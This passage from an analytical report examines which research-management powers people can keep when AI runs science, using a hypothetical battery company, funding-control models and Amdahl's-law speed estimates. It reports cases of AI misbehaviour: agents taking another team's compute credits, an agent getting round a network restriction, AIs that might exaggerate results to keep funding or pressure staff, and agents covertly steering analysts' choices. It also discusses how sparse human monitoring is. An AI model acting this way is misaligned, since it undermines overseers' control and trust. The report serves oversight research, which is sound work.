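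This mainly concerns the AI's reasons for seeking power, while the table mostly records the means to get it. Oppenheimer cared intensely about the outcome but didn't control the sites or the overall budget. An AI could also be strongly goal-directed about its research while people controlled the money, the staff and the final decisions. Barnett and Gillen doubt that this arrangement would hold against a capable AI whose goals had gone wrong, since the AI would treat it as an obstacle, but no case in the table tests this.

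### Research as a set of bounded services

AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve are close to the bounded services that Drexler had in mind. So is Robin, which gave its proposals to people and waited for data.

The diamond laboratory also divided its work like a set of services. Each agent had its own task and saw only some of the documents, partly to stop the agents from reinforcing each other's mistakes. But their access was less separate than their jobs. The manager had a browser and remote access to both the experimentalist and the computational researcher on the supercomputer. The PI kept a single running conversation from the choice of question to the manuscript. An agent in either position could have done a lot to steer the whole study, although nothing suggests that one tried.

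Several bounded services can also combine into a process with no clear end. Suppose one service proposes electrolytes, another tests them and a third uses the results to ask for more proposals. Each finishes its job every day, but the loop keeps spending the battery company's money until someone stops it. The loop as a whole needs a budget and a stopping rule, and someone has to be responsible for both, as a human was in all five AI cases.

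Drexler's picture therefore fits the record so far fairly well. It is less informative about the continuity a long programme needs, such as remembering why the company abandoned a solvent a year ago and whether the reason still applies. People could provide this continuity, as Groves did for the atomic bomb. If a planning service provided it instead, that service's job would last as long as the programme.

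### A system that only explains and predicts

The Scientist AI that Bengio and his colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would remove the planner's motives altogether. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to what they produce. The paper's conclusion lists general intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness as the three pillars of agency. The Scientist AI is meant to have only the first, whereas AlphaFold is safe largely because it can do only one thing.

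Bengio and his colleagues argue that people can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs, so an AI doesn't need to pursue goals to suggest a good experiment. The diamond study shows how this could work. Suppose a system thought the calibration law and its simpler rivals equally likely. Under the design that the PI rejected, they all predicted the same results, so the experiment would have left the odds at 50:50 whatever happened. Under the second design, the law predicted 39.7, give or take 1.3, and the rivals predicted zero, so one clean run could nearly settle the matter. The system could choose the second design just by comparing these predictions.

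A Scientist AI could probably also have rejected proposals that were already known and suggested the room lights as an explanation for the jump. It could not have taken the measurements or decided to run the experiment again. People or other AI agents would have to do that, and using agents would bring back the risks the Scientist AI is meant to avoid. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky. This might catch a dangerous voltage, but it seems less likely to catch a manager that asks for sixty charging machines when thirty would do, since no single purchase is harmful.

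They also consider predictions that influence the world. An AI's election forecast might change the result, so they propose asking the AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. That suits a question about physics but is awkward for the battery company, which wants to know what will happen if it follows the AI's plan. The chemists could avoid this problem by asking what would happen if they tested forty particular mixtures, without mentioning where the list came from. But if they asked every week and always tested whatever scored highest, a system with no goals would still be choosing most of their experiments.

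Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI of the general kind that Bengio and his colleagues describe, so the cases test the idea only indirectly. They suggest that such an AI would work best in mathematics and prediction, where research is easiest to separate from its management. A proof needs no suppliers or technicians, and checking it can be much easier than finding it. The five physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills result confirmed that the Lean version matched the problem, though they admitted that they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

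A strict checker also makes failed attempts harmless. If an AI submits ten thousand faulty proofs to Lean, Lean is as reliable at rejecting the ten-thousandth as the first. In experiments, however, a failure can pass by luck. If a useless electrolyte has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test, an AI that tests fifty of them has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false success. Managing a laboratory therefore includes keeping count of the attempts and deciding when a surprising result should be repeated.

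Even in mathematics, people still do part of the work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that in November 2026 Alpöge claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, together with Anthropic's Claude. He chose the approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he admitted he couldn't yet explain. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the Lean file is the Riemann hypothesis, and no outsider had reported doing so when he announced the proof.

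### Programmes that last for years

None of the five AI systems has run a programme lasting several years. AlphaFold took years to build, but people managed that work. The Navier–Stokes agents finished in less than four days, and each of the two main diamond runs lasted about six hours. None of the agents needed a goal horizon longer than a few days, and none had to order equipment a year ahead, win a second round of funding or tell a colleague that her line of work was ending.

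AI research itself is the nearest thing to a long research programme with AI working inside it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. By Anthropic's measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a person was choosing the direction.

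These figures come from the company and use its own definitions, but they describe an expensive, multi-year programme in which AI does most of the detailed work. As far as public sources show, senior people still set the broad direction and make the decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues don't expect this to last, because each step done by a person becomes a bottleneck once machines do everything around it.

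## Which of them can stay with human managers, and what does that cost?

Pistillo and colleagues argue that every step people keep becomes a bottleneck. If they are right, the battery company should keep the steps that do the most for safety and take the least time. To choose them, it can start from the management powers that funders have withheld from scientists for decades. Scientists have done a great deal of good normal science under these arrangements.

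### How funders hold powers back

In the United States, a federal research grant normally goes to a university rather than to the scientist who wrote the proposal. The university employs the staff, pays the bills and usually owns the equipment. The scientist chooses the experiments and can move much of the money between them, but needs the funder's permission to change the project's scope. Some grants can't be renewed, such as the NIH's R21 award for exploratory work, which has traditionally lasted up to two years with at most $275,000 for direct costs. At large telescopes, a committee awards the observing nights, and an astronomer who wants more has to apply again.

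Other funders release money in stages. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress created in 1982, first pays a firm a modest sum to show that an idea is feasible. A firm that succeeds can then compete for a larger award to develop the idea.

The US Department of Energy has a more formal version for its big construction projects, such as particle accelerators. Each project has to pass a series of "critical decisions", and the more it costs, the more senior the official who makes them:

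- CD-0 accepts that the department needs the project.
- CD-1 chooses a general approach and a rough range of costs.
- CD-2 fixes the scope, schedule and budget against which officials will judge the project.
- CD-3 allows construction to start.
- CD-4 accepts the finished project or allows it to begin operating.

An official can also approve early purchases of parts that take a long time to arrive. If the expected cost rises more than 50 per cent above the top of the CD-1 range before the budget is fixed, the department has to reconsider its choice of approach. It reconsidered a neutrino project run from Fermilab, near Chicago, after the estimate rose from under $2 billion to more than $3 billion, and approved it again in 2023. Between these decisions, a project's engineers make thousands of choices without asking anyone in Washington.

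The NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering sort experiments by risk. A laboratory can do some experiments freely, and others as long as it notifies its university's safety committee when it starts. Riskier ones need the committee's approval beforehand. A few, such as making a dangerous microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, also need the approval of the NIH director.

### The same rules for an AI

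The battery company could copy the R21 and give its AI a non-renewable allowance. The AI would keep the budget power to spend money but not the one to raise more. This removes a reason to seek power, because an AI that can't win more money gains nothing by impressing the board. But the allowance has to be final in practice. Scientists often use an R21 to collect the early results they need for a bigger grant, and an AI could use its allowance in the same way if the company chose the manager of its next search according to how this one went. An AI whose allowance is too small would also still have a reason to take someone else's money, as happened when the agents took another team's credits.

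Staged funding limits the AI's means, since it can commit only one stage's money at a time. But it can also give the AI another reason to seek power, because the board decides after each stage whether to continue. Suppose the search has four stages worth 25 results each, and the second has gone badly. An honest report gives a 60 per cent chance that the board continues, and an exaggerated one gives 90 per cent. With 50 results still to come, an AI that cares about the whole search can expect to gain 15 results by exaggerating. If an outside laboratory repeats the key measurement and the board closes the programme whenever it finds an exaggeration, honesty has the higher expected return once the laboratory catches more than one exaggeration in three.

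Requiring people to authorize critical decisions limits an AI's means of gaining power, but it doesn't remove the AI's reasons to seek it. An AI that wants sixty charging machines will still want them after the board refuses, and it may then have a reason to influence whoever decides.

Pre-approving some classes of experiment also leaves part of actuation with human managers. The AI could mix familiar solvents without asking, but would have to notify a chemist when it heated a cell within an agreed range and get approval before doing anything that might start a fire. The agent in the dye experiment already worked under limits like these.

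If human managers do the hiring and write the performance reviews, the AI can't use those decisions to pressure staff who might report it. It would still benefit from their goodwill, but a technician whose job doesn't depend on the AI has much less to fear from complaining about it.

None of these practices shortens the goal horizon, which is the feature most closely tied to the reason for seeking power. The nearest equivalent is a fixed term, such as the three to five years for which DARPA, the US defence research agency, normally hires its programme managers. But a person who has to leave still cares about what happens afterwards, so the company would need a stronger limit for an AI. The chief chemist could be responsible for the two-year plan and give the AI work that is finished and scored within a day or a week.

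| Existing practice | Rule for the AI | What people keep | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewable grant | One final allowance | Raising money | Removes a reason, if the allowance is really final |
| Staged funding | New money only after a review | Money for later stages | Limits means, but can add a reason to exaggerate |
| Critical decisions | People approve a short list of large steps | Authorization | Limits means |
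| Classes of experiment | Free, notify or ask first, according to risk | The most dangerous physical actions | Limits means |
| University as employer | People hire, review and dismiss | Power over staff | Limits means and protects those who report problems |
| Fixed term of office | A person owns the long plan, and the AI gets short tasks | The long planning horizon | Removes a reason, if the AI's goals end with the task |

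If an AI wanted more power, most of these rules wouldn't change that. The two that remove a reason to seek power depend on facts about the AI's goals that the company can't check directly, so it would be unwise to rely on them alone.

### How much speed people cost

Suppose a programme takes people one unit of time when they do everything. If they keep a share h of the work and an AI does the rest s times faster, the programme takes h + (1 − h)/s, so it speeds up by a factor of

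1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If an AI works 20 times faster than people, a programme speeds up about 6.9 times when people keep 10 per cent of the work and about 14.5 times when they keep 2 per cent.

| Share people keep | AI 20 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI unlimitedly fast |
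|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 14.5 | 33.6 | 50 |
| None | 20 | 100 | No limit |

The last column is 1/h, which gives Barnett and Gillen's 97 per cent for a thirtyfold speed-up. The top row matches an argument about programming by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. If the work other than writing code takes up half the time and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The limit is higher if, for example, a team can use quickly written code to test ideas it would otherwise have spent time discussing.

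The table also shows why the pressure to remove people grows as AI gets faster. Cutting people's share of the work from 2 per cent to zero makes the programme 1.4 times faster if the AI is 20 times faster than people, and three times faster if it is 100 times faster. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person. Removing the wait would make each session up to five times shorter, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the research as much, since people often leave one session waiting while they attend to another.

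Keeping decisions with people slows a project less when much of its time goes to laboratory work that an AI can't speed up. Suppose the electrolyte search takes 24 months, eight of them spent charging and discharging the final cells, which no AI can speed up. If the AI does everything else 20 times faster, the search takes 8.8 months. If people keep 2 per cent of the original work, about half a month, it takes 9.3 months. The speed-up falls only from 2.7 times to 2.6, so a company that has to wait for cells anyway loses very little time by leaving its large decisions to people. Even if people keep 10 per cent, the search takes about 11 months.

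The work that people keep includes checking, which is easy to underestimate. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that verification limits autonomous science today more than the models' ability does.

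### Five decisions or two thousand

The same share of people's time can go to very different kinds of control. Two years of full-time work come to about 4,000 hours. If the search has 2,000 steps and a chemist takes 12 minutes to approve each one, the approvals take 400 hours, or 10 per cent of the total. If the company instead reserves five critical decisions for people, who spend two working days on each, the decisions take 80 hours, or 2 per cent. The programme runs 6.9 times faster in the first case and 14.5 times faster in the second.

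The gap widens if the AI also has to wait an hour for a free chemist at each of the 2,000 approvals and can do nothing in the meantime. The search then takes 2,580 hours and runs only about one and a half times faster than people alone. The five large decisions can be delayed too, but the company knows when they are coming and can start a review while the previous stage is still running, much as the Department of Energy approves parts with long delivery times before construction. It can't do that with small steps, because each one depends on the result of the last.

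A chemist who approves every step may even have less control than one who approves five, because someone with 1,999 similar requests to get through is likely to treat each one as a formality.

OpenAI's long-running model took steps that each looked acceptable but led to results nobody would have approved. Managers who make only five decisions in two years would miss most such sequences, though pre-approved classes of experiment cover some of them. The chemists could also pick 20 of the 2,000 steps at random and spend an hour checking each, which would add half a percentage point to their share of the work and reduce the speed-up from 14.5 times to 13.6. This would slow the work only slightly, but it would probably miss a rare fault.

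People's share would grow if the search had to stop whenever it needed staff. Hiring six people at 40 hours each takes 240 hours, or 6 per cent of the original work. But the company can hire most of them before the search begins, and people can interview a technician while the AI continues the screening.

### Branwen's argument for agents

Keeping human managers slows the work, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that it also makes the results worse. He was responding to the idea that developers could stay safe by building "tool" AIs, which only inform and advise while people act. He expected agents, which choose their own actions, to outperform them. An adviser has to wait for someone to read its advice and carry it out, which is too slow for work such as high-speed trading. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which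 data to collect, which parts of it to attend to, which calculations are worth doing and which experiment to run next.

Choosing each test after seeing the last result can save a lot of testing. Suppose chemists want to find the voltage at which a mixture breaks down. There are 1,000 possible settings, and the mixture survives all of them up to some limit and fails above it. If the chemists have to write down every test in advance, they may need about a thousand tests to find the limit exactly. An AI that can see each result before picking the next test can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs about ten. Chemists know this method too, but a real search has dozens of quantities to vary at once, and there an AI may well choose better than they do.

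But the AI doesn't need the robot or the money to get this advantage. If it only recommends each test and the technicians always follow its advice, it learns just as much, but more slowly. Branwen's argument is therefore strong against having people choose the experiments each week, but much weaker against having them approve the budget, do the hiring or make the five large decisions.

At Google's data centres, an AI system went from giving advice to acting on it. In 2016 the system, from DeepMind, began advising operators on how to cool the buildings with less energy. The operators found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly, within safety limits and with operators able to take over at any time. This saved the operators work, but it isn't clear that the system cooled the buildings better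 than before. Google reported energy savings of about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after several months, but it had claimed up to 40 per cent for the advisory version, on a different comparison.

Later developments count partly against Branwen. Language models learned most of their general knowledge by predicting text that people had chosen for them, without acting on anything. But, roughly as he predicted, developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and on letting models run programs and see the results, to make them good at long tasks. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of agents in business use, most of which took only a handful of steps before a person intervened. The companies named reliability as the main obstacle, so this may only mean that the agents weren't yet good enough to leave alone.

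Some evidence also suggests that people can keep the largest choice, which problem to work on, and lose almost nothing by doing so. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how, in August 2026, an Anthropic staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, which concerns where certain points called zeros lie, but it proved that more than 66 per cent of them lie in the predicted place. The previous best was about 42 per cent. Mathematicians then condensed and checked the argument. The staff member had set the direction in one sentence, and the model probably wouldn't have done better by picking the problem itself.

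Branwen's economic argument depends on competition. If a rival of the battery company let its AI make every decision, it would finish the 4,000 hours of work in 200 hours at 20 times human speed. The battery company, which kept five decisions for its human managers, would take 276. For a battery that will sell for ten years, a lead of less than two working weeks hardly matters. It matters much more in AI research, where a faster company can use its better models to go faster still.

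### Who leads research at the AI companies

AI companies are therefore the place to look for signs that people are handing over decisions to AI. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, which they split into direction-setting and authorization. They judge that the handover of decisions is the least advanced. They say completing it would be a step change, because an AI that chose the research agenda and approved its own proposals could steer a company's work towards models that are harder to monitor.

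Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. More than 90 per cent of the work is at least at the next level down, where AI does large parts under close direction. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. These averages could hide one line of research in which AI leads every task, so Pistillo and colleagues want the companies to report each line separately.

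In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so people supplied about 15 per cent of the workdays. The two kinds of workday are almost certainly not worth the same, and an hour a person spends choosing a question may matter more than a week agents spend answering it.

The division looks similar outside programming companies. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming assistant, and found that people mostly decide what to build and the agent decides how.

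The most independent evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that people still controlled the process and that most of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

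So at least one company has roughly doubled its pace while people kept the main decisions. In informal polls, staff who used its best internal model estimated that the model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed isn't the company's. If the estimates were right and research as a whole went twice as fast, the speed formula would put the share of the work that hadn't sped up at about 45 per cent. Much of that share could be time spent waiting for computers rather than people.

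Outsiders can't check this well. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

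METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic gave to safety work, but that check was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues want to track computing power more than any other resource, and they propose that companies report how much of it agents can allocate to experiments without asking. An agent that can choose its own questions but must request every large run can do far less harm with a bad choice. For the battery company, the equivalent is the discretionary budget, which is much easier to measure than an AI's intentions.

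### How much people look at

Keeping the right to decide is of little use to human managers who don't know what is going on. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what agents do inside the AI companies. They calculated Anthropic's share from published figures. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week in total. People read about 50 of these, or around one in every one to two million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

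Reading a small share of the cases may be enough if the monitors reliably pass the worst 50 to people. But Anthropic said it hadn't extensively evaluated the steps in which AI summarises the flagged cases and people review them. The monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents.

The speed of oversight matters as well as its coverage. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got round a network restriction. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. In that time, an agent that works 20 times faster than a person could do about 50 hours of human work.

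### A trial with hidden preferences

Even people who look carefully may end up making the decision the AI favours. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in a trial published in October 2026. They asked analysts experienced in working out causes from data to advise an imaginary farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advice service for its members. Each analyst had to choose between two reasonable methods four times, such as whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

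Fifty analysts worked with Claude Code. For each choice, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which method the agent would favour. They told the agent to argue for that method without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went the other way. With no influence, the analysts should have chosen the favoured method about half the time. They chose it 86 per cent of the time, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the agents changed about 72 per cent of the choices that would have been different.

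Forming an opinion first gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. Those who had already stated a preference dropped it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed, and in only 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain a choice, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said where the argument came from. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

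The agent's preference had less effect on the analysts' final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, against 36 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative. The researchers think this is because by then the analysts had numbers and a threshold to compare them with, a productivity improvement of 3 to 4 per cent. This suggests that the battery company should set its pass marks before the AI argues for anything. That wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent's earlier advice may have affected the numbers themselves, as the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel notes.

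The trial probably overstates how often this would happen at work. It had one task, and the researchers had deliberately given the agents strong preferences, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* points out. Both methods were also defensible, so an analyst lost little by going along with the agent. People might resist more if the agent argued for something plainly wrong. The agents also seem to have been useful. The 50 analysts who used one typically finished in 65 minutes, and three of them made serious errors. The 11 who chose to work without one typically took 90 minutes, and six made serious errors. Those 11 had less experience on average, though, so the agents may not be the reason for the difference.

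But the finding fits older evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from a confident suggestion. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. In another study, estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had altered. The altered prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but most of the agents, unlike the students, didn't admit it.

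*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. In the paper's model, a boss who hasn't investigated a proposal usually accepts what a better-informed subordinate recommends. If the battery company's board looks into only one proposal in five, and the AI always knows more, the AI has real authority over the other four even though the board signs them all.

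The remedy is to give people some information that doesn't come through the AI. Before each of the five large decisions, a chemist could spend a day going through the raw data and write down a recommendation without seeing the AI's. A second system could argue for the opposite choice. These extra days would raise people's share of the work from 2 to 3 per cent and lower the speed-up from 14.5 times to 12.7. Since 60 per cent of the analysts abandoned an opinion they had already stated, the board should probably read the version of the recommendation that the chemist wrote before the AI replied.

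Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing whether such authority is real by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the AI's genuine ones and counting how many people reject. American airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of imaginary weapons onto their screens. The battery company would need many flawed proposals for a reliable test. If its board rejected five out of five, it could still be missing almost half of them, because a board that catches only 55 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of catching five in a row. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least nine in ten, the board would have to reject about 30 in a row. Reviewing those at two days each would take 480 hours, six times as long as the board would spend on the real decisions. A company with dozens of programmes could spread the tests across them, but one with a single search would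 have to test people on smaller purchases and hope that they are as careful with the large ones.
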